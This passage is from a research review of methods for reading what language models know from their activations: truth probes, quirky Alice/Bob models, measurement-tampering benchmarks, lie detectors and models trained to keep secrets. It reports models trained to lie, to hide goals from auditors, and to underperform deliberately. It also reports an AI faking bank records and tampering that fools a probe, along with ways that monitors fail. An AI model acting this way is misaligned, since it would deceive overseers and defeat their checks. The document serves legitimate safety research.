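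The experimenter may also have chosen the wrong layer. In Yu and colleagues' models, single directions were most effective between about 60% and 75% of the way through the network, and much less effective in the very last layers. The direction itself may also be poor. On the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark measured effects of 0.07 and 0.13 for a direction found by logistic regression on number comparisons, and 0.77 and 0.90 on the same test statements for the difference of means on cities. If they had tried only the first direction, they might have concluded that the model barely uses truth.

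Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment, although earlier researchers had found a linear sentiment direction. This most likely reflects a limit of the method, since it seems implausible that these models don't represent whether a film review is positive.

### Agreement and conflict between the designs

Marks and Tegmark's study is the best one for comparing transfer and intervention tests, because it applied both to the same directions. The results agree fairly well for the 70-billion-parameter model. In that model, probes trained on number comparisons were accurate on statements about Spanish words, and shifting activations along the same directions made the model treat true statements as entirely false. Making it treat false statements as true was harder, with effects of 0.54 to 0.66.

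On the 13-billion-parameter model, the probe accuracy tests and the editing tests gave conflicting results. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish words but made the edits less effective. With difference of means, the effect of edits to make false statements look true fell from 0.71 to 0.26. The direction for likely text showed the opposite pattern, failing as a truth probe on several sets but having an effect of 0.70 when used for edits. This may be because truth and probability are strongly linked in the Spanish statements, which makes the two features hard to tell apart there. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain either result.

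When transfer tests and interventions give conflicting results, it is sensible to trust neither alone. A direction that transfers but doesn't steer the model may still be useful for classifying statements. If a direction steers but doesn't transfer, it may control the model's answer without representing whether the statement is true. Most of the evidence comes from only one kind of test. Bao and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues ran no interventions, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether their vectors could classify statements.

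Human opinion could explain even full agreement. Bao and colleagues say their probes probably detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. To separate the model's knowledge from human opinion, an experimenter needs statements on which the two differ, and must know which answer matches each.

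## Experiments on models trained to know one thing and say another

Testing whether a method reads a model's knowledge requires cases where the model has the right answer but gives a wrong one, and the experimenter must know both answers. Ordinary models seldom provide such clear cases, so researchers create them by training a model to answer correctly under one condition and wrongly under another, such as a particular name in the prompt. They then check whether the method still finds the right answer when the model gives the wrong one.

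### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built 12 sets of two-choice questions, with a character's name in every prompt. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it was Bob. For addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "23 + 45 = 78" true and "23 + 45 = 68" false. Bob calls a city the capital of its region if it is the largest city there, and calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Some of these rules often give the right answer, so Bob is more like someone using bad shortcuts than a liar who reverses every answer.

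The researchers trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. To change the models as little as possible, they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, because overseers in ELK can label only the cases where they can check that the model is right. In a harder version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number for sums, and by how small the population was for cities.

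Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts it recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and its score is measured against the correct answers. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The table gives the average share of this gap that each method recovered. Linear discriminant analysis is a supervised method that accounts for how activations scatter around their averages.

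| Method | All of Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| First principal component of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

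These are good results for probes trained without any prompts that mention Bob, though they varied by subject. On the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for reviews and for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% for science questions.

The share CCS recovered fell from 54% to 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, even though not needing labels should have given it an advantage there. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 67% to −1% when a mixture of prompt formats replaced a single one, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

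### Which layer to read

The probes recovered the right answer best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. A user who can label only Alice's prompts can't detect this, so Mallen and colleagues needed a rule for choosing the layer in advance. They took the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of its maximum. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88. All the figures in the table use this rule.

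*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a late layer can mislead. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns reward for telling an ally the bit and telling a rival the opposite. In prompts with an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those prompts might be reading either. In prompts with a rival, they are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is a, its AUROC for the expected answer is 1 − a.

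On a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, a probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts reached 1.000 on the same activations, and the first probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers. The true bit could therefore still be decoded, although someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might conclude from its final-layer score that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled cases of deception, which an overseer who hasn't yet caught the model would not have. Adding the second probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little evidence that the model uses that direction.

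The prompt states the bit, so a probe could be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu also tried prompts from which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. On Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of prompt was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, as expected if the model computes the answer partway through its layers. However, that model deceived rivals only part of the time.

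Mallen and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and testing them on Alice's prompts. These probes did not simply follow the model's output either. This suggests that the model represents both characters' answers whichever name is in the prompt. If so, the training labels determine which character's answer a probe reads, and a probe that can read Alice's answer doesn't show that this answer is the model's own view.

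### Anomaly detectors on quirky models

An overseer could also look for signs that the model is working in an unusual way, as in ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues built a simple version. For each prompt, they collected the outputs of the probes at every layer, then measured how far this list was from the average list for Alice's easy questions, relative to how much those lists varied. For a single number, if the normal values average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 is four standard deviations away. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

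Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noted that every normal prompt in this test contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by reacting to any other name. They replaced the two names with 16 that signal correct answers and 16 that signal faulty ones. They trained detectors on prompts with four names from the first group and tested them on twelve other names from each group. On Mistral 7B, this change improved detection on only one set of questions and often made it much worse. The comparison used activations directly instead of probe outputs, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the 0.95 came from the name.

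Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked on every model and task. Their best one, which could also use unlabelled test prompts, averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama. Among detectors trained only on trusted prompts, the best averages were 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Results varied even more by subject. The best detectors for arithmetic were nearly perfect on both models. For product reviews, where Llama had clearly learned Bob's behaviour, detectors averaged 0.53 and the best scored 0.74.

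The detectors also flagged Bob's prompts about as well when Bob's answer was correct as when it was wrong. This isn't necessarily a fault, since an anomaly detector is supposed to flag a different way of reaching an answer. But it means that an alarm gives little evidence about whether the answer is false.

### Faked sensors

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created the setup closest to the SmartVault. They wrote short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each take a few actions. One sensor then reports the greatest shine of any object in the vault, a second reports the greatest hardness, and a third describes the contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has put in an equally hard rock and rewritten the code behind the shine and description sensors,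 so all three sensors still indicate a diamond.

The researchers trained a small code model to predict the sensor readings, which it did with an AUROC of 0.97. They did not train it to say where the diamond was. The data included 5,000 trusted programs, with actions simple enough that the sensors never falsely showed the diamond as present, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three sensors were positive and the diamond was present. In another 10%, all three were positive but the diamond was gone. The task was to score the first group above the second without any labels for the untrusted programs. A reporter that repeats what the sensors show would do no better than chance, because they show the same thing in both groups.

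One technique uses failed tampering. In some untrusted programs the sensors disagree, which suggests something interfered with them. The experimenter trains a probe to tell these programs from trusted ones, then applies it to programs where the sensors agree.

Another technique erases information about what the sensors show from the activations, then trains a probe on the trusted cases. The earlier SmartVault example shows why this might work. Its activation is (t, 3h), where t is the predictor's verdict and h is what a viewer would believe from the sensors. If a fifth of the untrusted cases that look safe are fakes, the average activation is (0.6, 3) for "looks safe" and (−1, −3) for "looks gone". The difference is (1.6, 6). Erasing that direction leaves only the perpendicular one, (6, −1.6), whose score is in the table.

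| Case | Activation | Score with (6, −1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond safe | (1, 3) | +1.2 |
| Trusted, diamond gone | (−1, −3) | −1.2 |
| Diamond gone, sensors faked | (−1, 3) | −10.8 |

The trusted cases show that positive means safe, and the probe then classifies the faked case correctly, which the ordinary recipes failed to do. The untrusted data must contain some tampering, though nobody has to know which cases were tampered with. Without any tampering, the difference would be (2, 6), and erasing it would completely remove the trusted cases' signal.

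In the diamond programs, four techniques beat simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well these worked, writing in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the true labels and in another that the four nearly matched it. The results on their three other datasets were weaker. One contains stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may fake the bank records instead. Several techniques beat the baselines on this dataset but fell far short of the probe trained on true labels, and some simple methods trained on trusted cases ranked fakes above real successes. In another dataset, about whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, no technique beat the best simple baseline.

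The diamond programs test whether a method can separate what happened from what an observer would conclude, which the Alice and Bob experiments don't. But the tampering came from templates the researchers wrote by hand, not from an AI searching for ways around the detector. The researchers expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases. It is also unclear whether the model always works out the truth. Roger and colleagues note that a model might be able to predict a program's test results without computing whether the program is correct.

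### Probes for deception

Other probes are trained to detect deception itself. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts that told a model to be honest or to deceive, and reported that one probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the cut-off, and after they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2%.

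Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches about 73% of them at that rate raises about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A probe can have this problem despite a high AUROC. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents has an AUROC of 0.979, yet it catches 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts, so it can detect signs of deception in a transcript but not what Gemini knew.

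Cooney and colleagues also compared models told to lie with models trained to lie. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and checked that each model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) stated the hidden fact. One model uses feminine endings when it translates a user's sentence into French, reasoning that the user is female, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

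On ordinary models told to lie, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, two earlier detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50. A new probe that reads the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it lied scored 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the secret, which gave this detector an advantage.

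Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on several of these models. They trained larger probes, which combine many layers and tokens, on about 153,000 transcripts. Most of the lies in these transcripts contradict a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the text, so the label doesn't depend on which model wrote them. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, each of which denied having various goals. Two models can give the same denial when only one is lying, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one it is. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. A simpler baseline, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied, did about equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

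One of the eight models steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but treats users of a free service normally. When the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When the prompt identified the user as a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no such goal. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would therefore get a denial that appears honest, even though the model pursues the goal with enterprise customers.

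They explain the failure on mathematics similarly, arguing that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked. When they added an example of the model deliberately underperforming to the prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But if researchers treat a low score as evidence that the belief is missing, they need some other way to establish what the model believes. Otherwise, no result could count against the probe.

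### Detecting a lie and recovering the fact

A perfect lie detector recovers the hidden fact directly only when there are two possible answers. If a model lies when it says the diamond is in the vault, it believes the diamond is gone. But if it lies when it says it doesn't know a secret word, the detector doesn't reveal the word. In *Rift* (2026), a small experiment, a detector separated bluffs from truthful answers perfectly on two models, but attempts to extract the truth had only modest success.

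An interrogator could learn more about the word by asking a series of yes-no questions, such as whether it comes in the first half of the dictionary. Ten reliable readings would identify one word out of 1,024. But if each reading were right 90% of the time, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time. The interrogator must also know what to ask about. Hollinsworth and colleagues could name each model's hidden goal in their questions because they already knew it.

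A model can also give a false answer without lying. Bob's answers come from bad rules, and training doesn't require the model to represent them as deceptive. The SmartVault's predictor doesn't lie either, so a lie detector would find nothing, but a direct translator would report that the diamond is gone.

### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set the harder task of finding a secret. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny knowing it. One family gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an instruction encoded in the prompt but refuses to reveal the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using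 different tools.

When the auditor asked directly, the most successful tools needed no access to activations. One began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another made the model write the user's next message, on the theory that the model had learned to keep secrets only in its own replies. With these tools, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

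The tools that read activations also helped on these two secrets, but less. One, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer to show which words score highest there. Others used sparse autoencoders to find active features, then gave the auditor either words related to those features or descriptions of them; the words helped more. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret, these tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings.

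The secret word was the hardest to find by direct questioning, and nearly every tool failed. The model had learned to suppress that English word, and writing the start of the model's reply for it worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. A secret can therefore stay out of a model's output for a fairly shallow reason.

The training method also matters. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the tools that read them unrealistically effective on the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation. They still warn that a secret learned over long and varied training might be spread through the network in a way that is harder to read.

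### What planted knowledge can test

In all of these experiments, the hidden fact is easy to state in human terms. The quirky models had already learned about cities, sums and reviews from human text, and the researchers then trained them to give the correct human labels in Alice's prompts. A short fine-tuning run added the faulty answers. This training was unlikely to replace the models' existing concepts, so a probe only had to find one that the model was trained to use, such as whether a sum is correct. The experiments therefore don't test the ontology mismatch that worries ARC most, where a probe would have to translate from concepts no human has.

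The experiments with quirky models also can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or informed human opinion. Mallen and colleagues made the model's output differ from the truth, so a probe that recovers Alice's answer in Bob's prompts isn't just reading the output. But an informed person would also give Alice's answer, so a direction for informed opinion would pass the same test. The experiments with faked sensors partly avoid this problem, because the right answer differs from what someone who saw only the sensors would conclude, though a programmer could still find the right answer by reading the code.

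Mallen and colleagues reply that experiments on questions beyond human experts would be impractical, because nobody would have correct answers to score the probes against. They therefore imitate that situation by hiding the labels for hard questions from the probe and using them only to test it. They also chose plausible errors instead of random ones. Training all the model's weights, instead of a small addition to them, reduced the average share recovered only from 56% to 53%, so the results don't depend much on that choice. They argue that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes.

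It makes sense to start with quirky models, because if a method can't recover a familiar fact that the model has just learned to report under another name, there is little reason to trust it with an unfamiliar one. But this is an easy case, as the researchers largely concede. They say that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural workings, and that a model could hardly represent every possible character's knowledge in every context. They also did not test a model that uses the same untruthful process throughout and gives wrong answers only to questions people can't check. A human simulator would behave this way, and neither a name in the prompt nor a change of mechanism would reveal it.

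Experimenters also can't always be sure that planted knowledge took hold. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to deny a fact might come to believe the denial, or might just learn to produce it. The chain-of-thought check helps, but verifying a belief is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build verified tests only from beliefs that some existing method can detect. Those beliefs may be easier to detect than the ones that would require an ELK method.

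## Whether hidden states hold more than the output shows

A probe on a language model's activations can correctly answer questions that the model gets wrong, even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), for example, a linear model fitted to activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model did in its written answers. A probe can be more accurate than a written answer for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge, but many researchers conclude from such results that models know more than they say, as Orgad and colleagues did in the title of their 2025 paper.

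### What a probe has to beat

A written answer contains only part of the information in a model's output. Suppose a model has to say whether a conclusion follows from some premises. For a valid conclusion, it gives YES a score of 7 and NO a score of 3. For an invalid one, the scores are 6 and 5. It answers YES both times, so its accuracy is 50%. But the output margin, the YES score minus the NO score, is 4 for the valid conclusion and 1 for the invalid one. Classifying a conclusion as valid only if the margin is above 2.5 would get both right, without looking inside the model. To show that hidden states hold information the output doesn't, a probe therefore has to be more accurate than the margin as well as the written answer.

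Many questions don't have two fixed answer words, so researchers use other measures of the model's confidence. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a probe with three of them. One is the model's average uncertainty about each token as it writes, and another is how often repeated samples agree with its answer. The third, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct.

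These measures are easy to get wrong. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a library that measures the probability of the word "True" at a position where the model usually writes something else, such as an answer letter. For the model Qwen3-4B, the library's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.423 on exam questions and 0.185 on trivia, both worse than guessing. Adding the words "The possible answer is (" and comparing the scores for A and B raised the AUROC on the exam questions by 0.129, averaged over three models. A probe might therefore beat the library's P(True) because the library measures it at the wrong position, not because the model has hidden knowledge.

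A probe also has to beat predictions made from the visible text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. On a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while probes on the activations reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to see in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a rule based on length in all 20 runs.

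Finally, a probe is trained on correct answers, while the model's raw output is not adjusted using them. A fair comparison uses the same labels to adjust the output, at least to choose a cut-off.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a precise definition. They take a question with several correct and incorrect answers, score every answer, and compute

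K = (correct-incorrect pairs where the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities. The table shows an example in which Gemma-2-9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
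|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't appeared. The probe had a higher K than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of P(True), which was always the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

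This is among the best evidence for hidden knowledge. K compares answers to the same question, so the probe can't score higher by recognising hard questions. K also depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain the gap. However, the probe was trained on 2,000 examples and P(True) on none. The main comparison also lacks a separate model trained to judge the same questions and answers from their text, which would show how much of the gap comes from learning what a plausible answer looks like.

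For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This result is hard to use because the probe only ranks the answers it is given, so someone has to supply the correct one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the answer the model was most likely to write. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%.

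### MechELK

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *MechELK*. They say their method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find components that are more active when the question is followed by the correct answer than by a wrong one. It keeps those that make the model more likely to answer correctly, adds them to the activations and records the model's new answer.

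The experimenter therefore needs the correct answer before using the method to elicit it. An experimenter who supplied a wrong answer might also find components that make that answer more likely. Success would then show only that an experimenter can push the model towards an answer.

Park and colleagues compare MechELK with five other methods, all of which use activations. They don't test an output margin or a reader that sees only the text, so the 78.3% can't show that hidden states hold more than the output. They also report average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but the six accuracies they list for each method average 83.4% and 74.0%. The 78.3% deserves little weight, given these mismatches and the lack of a breakdown for it in the main results.

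### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues designed a test in which the written answer could reveal nothing. They gave a model some premises and a candidate conclusion, and it had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a negation. The arguments used 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics.

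Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But a linear probe trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the remaining one had an AUROC of 0.964. So far, this looks like a clear example of hidden states containing information that the output doesn't show.

However, the output margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The model always scored YES above NO, but by more when the conclusion was valid. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer would change. Replacing zero with a single threshold of about 2.9, fitted on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

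Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about 82%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged, so they mainly corrected the model's bias towards YES.

Larger models had less to correct, as the table shows.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
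| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion-parameter model because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem too.

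The probe's remaining advantage is small but real. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe got 52 of those right. But the probe also got about 30 wrong that the model had got right, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would add only about 22 correct answers in 1,200.

Part of the probe's success on the smallest model came from the wording of the conclusions. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. For invalid conclusions that swapped two roles and kept the same words, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. In those cases, the probe was detecting something the model had computed from the premises.

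### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information. In the miscalibrated case, the margin ranks the items well but the threshold is in the wrong place. In the concealed case, a probe can recover the verdict but the margin can't. In the absent case, neither the probe nor the margin can recover it.

For example, let v be 1 for a valid conclusion and −1 for an invalid one, and let a be an unrelated feature that is also 1 or −1.

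| Case | Activation | Output margin | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | (v, a) | v + 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Concealed | (v, a) | a + 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Absent | (0, a) | a + 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models always answer YES. Subtracting 5 from the margin completely fixes the miscalibrated model but doesn't help the others. Only the concealed case requires access to the activations to recover the verdict. Real models can combine these cases. For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, most of the problem was miscalibration, and the 0.076 gap between the margin and the probe is the concealed part.

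The researchers also tried a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to check its final position. The candidate positions give no clue, since every wrong one is the right answer to another item. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. With two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This gap of 0.118 is the largest that Villuri and colleagues measured. It appeared on a task that the model could only partly do, so concealment may matter most where a model's ability is just emerging.

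Some failures fit none of these cases. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer A or B instead of YES or NO, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The margin separated the verdicts almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, which no threshold can fix. A linear probe also cannot establish that information is "absent", since it would miss a comparison like the one between the lamp in the vault and the lamp in the video.

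These experiments used synthetic English text and models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. The trend suggests that the gap would stay small in larger models, but it comes from tasks those models have nearly mastered. The experiments also gave the models no incentive to hide anything. Training a model to deceive might stop its margin from revealing the verdict, though this doesn't always happen. For instance, Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie probes did no better than a simple baseline built from output probabilities.

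### A direction for correct answers

The choice of output baseline also matters for multiple-choice questions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 such questions, averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers, and used the resulting direction to choose answers to new questions. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction beat the models' own probabilities by up to 32.0 percentage points on science and general exam questions, and by 38.1 to 51.8 points on TruthfulQA.

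The baseline scored each answer by the probability the model gave its text, adjusted for length, without showing the model the options together. A correct answer in unusual words can therefore score lower than a wrong one in common words, even if the model would choose correctly from a list. A stronger baseline would list the options by letter in the prompt and compare the model's scores for the letters.

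The gains over the probability of the answer text therefore don't show that hidden states hold more than the output. The paper's online listing has a different title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests the same conclusion. On TruthfulQA, where the gains were largest, the direction may recover knowledge that doesn't appear in the output, or 50 labelled examples may be enough to learn how that test's true answers differ in style from its false ones.

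Armstrong and colleagues also compared directions fitted to different tasks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.17 in magnitude, and the highest was 0.31. They took this as evidence that models have separate directions for factual correctness and for avoiding popular misconceptions. Random directions are nearly perpendicular too, so the low values mainly show that the fitted directions have little in common.

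The transfer results are more informative. A direction fitted to science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.8 to 12.9 points in three small models, compared with at least 38 points for a direction fitted to TruthfulQA itself. The science direction lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points on a test of choosing the most natural ending for a passage. It also did not help a model choose among its own freely written trivia answers, where accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Each direction therefore picked out good answers to a particular kind of test rather than what the model believes.

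### What correctness probes track

Other probes predict whether a model's answer will be right. Researchers often present these predictions as evidence that the model knows when it is wrong, although the predictions don't reveal the right answer. The results from 2026 suggest several other things the probes could be tracking.

Question difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation for a probe's success. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on logic questions. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On 1,164 further questions, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness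 about as well as the probe did.

Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so its scores didn't reflect only difficulty. But another language model, trained to judge the text of the same 48 tokens, did about as well.

Counting how many of a model's answers agree is another strong baseline. When the model had answered a question several times, adding the probe to this count did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold.

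The date of a question's subject can also mislead a probe. Models do badly on events after their training ended, so a question that mentions 2025 is more likely to get a wrong answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore added obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline that used the question alone, and on the obscure facts it was 2.5 points less accurate than that baseline.

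Llama 3.2 3B differed from the other models in that its probe beat the baseline by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions and kept about 81% of its advantage when Kazei moved it between datasets. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it tends to answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no mention of similar training in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. If this training explains the difference, the signal in Llama exists because its developers rewarded it for predicting its own errors.

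Another possibility is that probes detect whether a question is hard for language models in general. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted a model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models reading the same questions. On standard tests, the model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than the other models' activations did. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which can hide any private knowledge a model has about itself.

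**Known and unknown facts** are easier to separate. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, asked five models about 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's sampled answers were correct, and unknown if fewer than 25% were. On three of the models, a probe using only the question separated known facts from facts the model never got right with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, lowest for the largest of the three.

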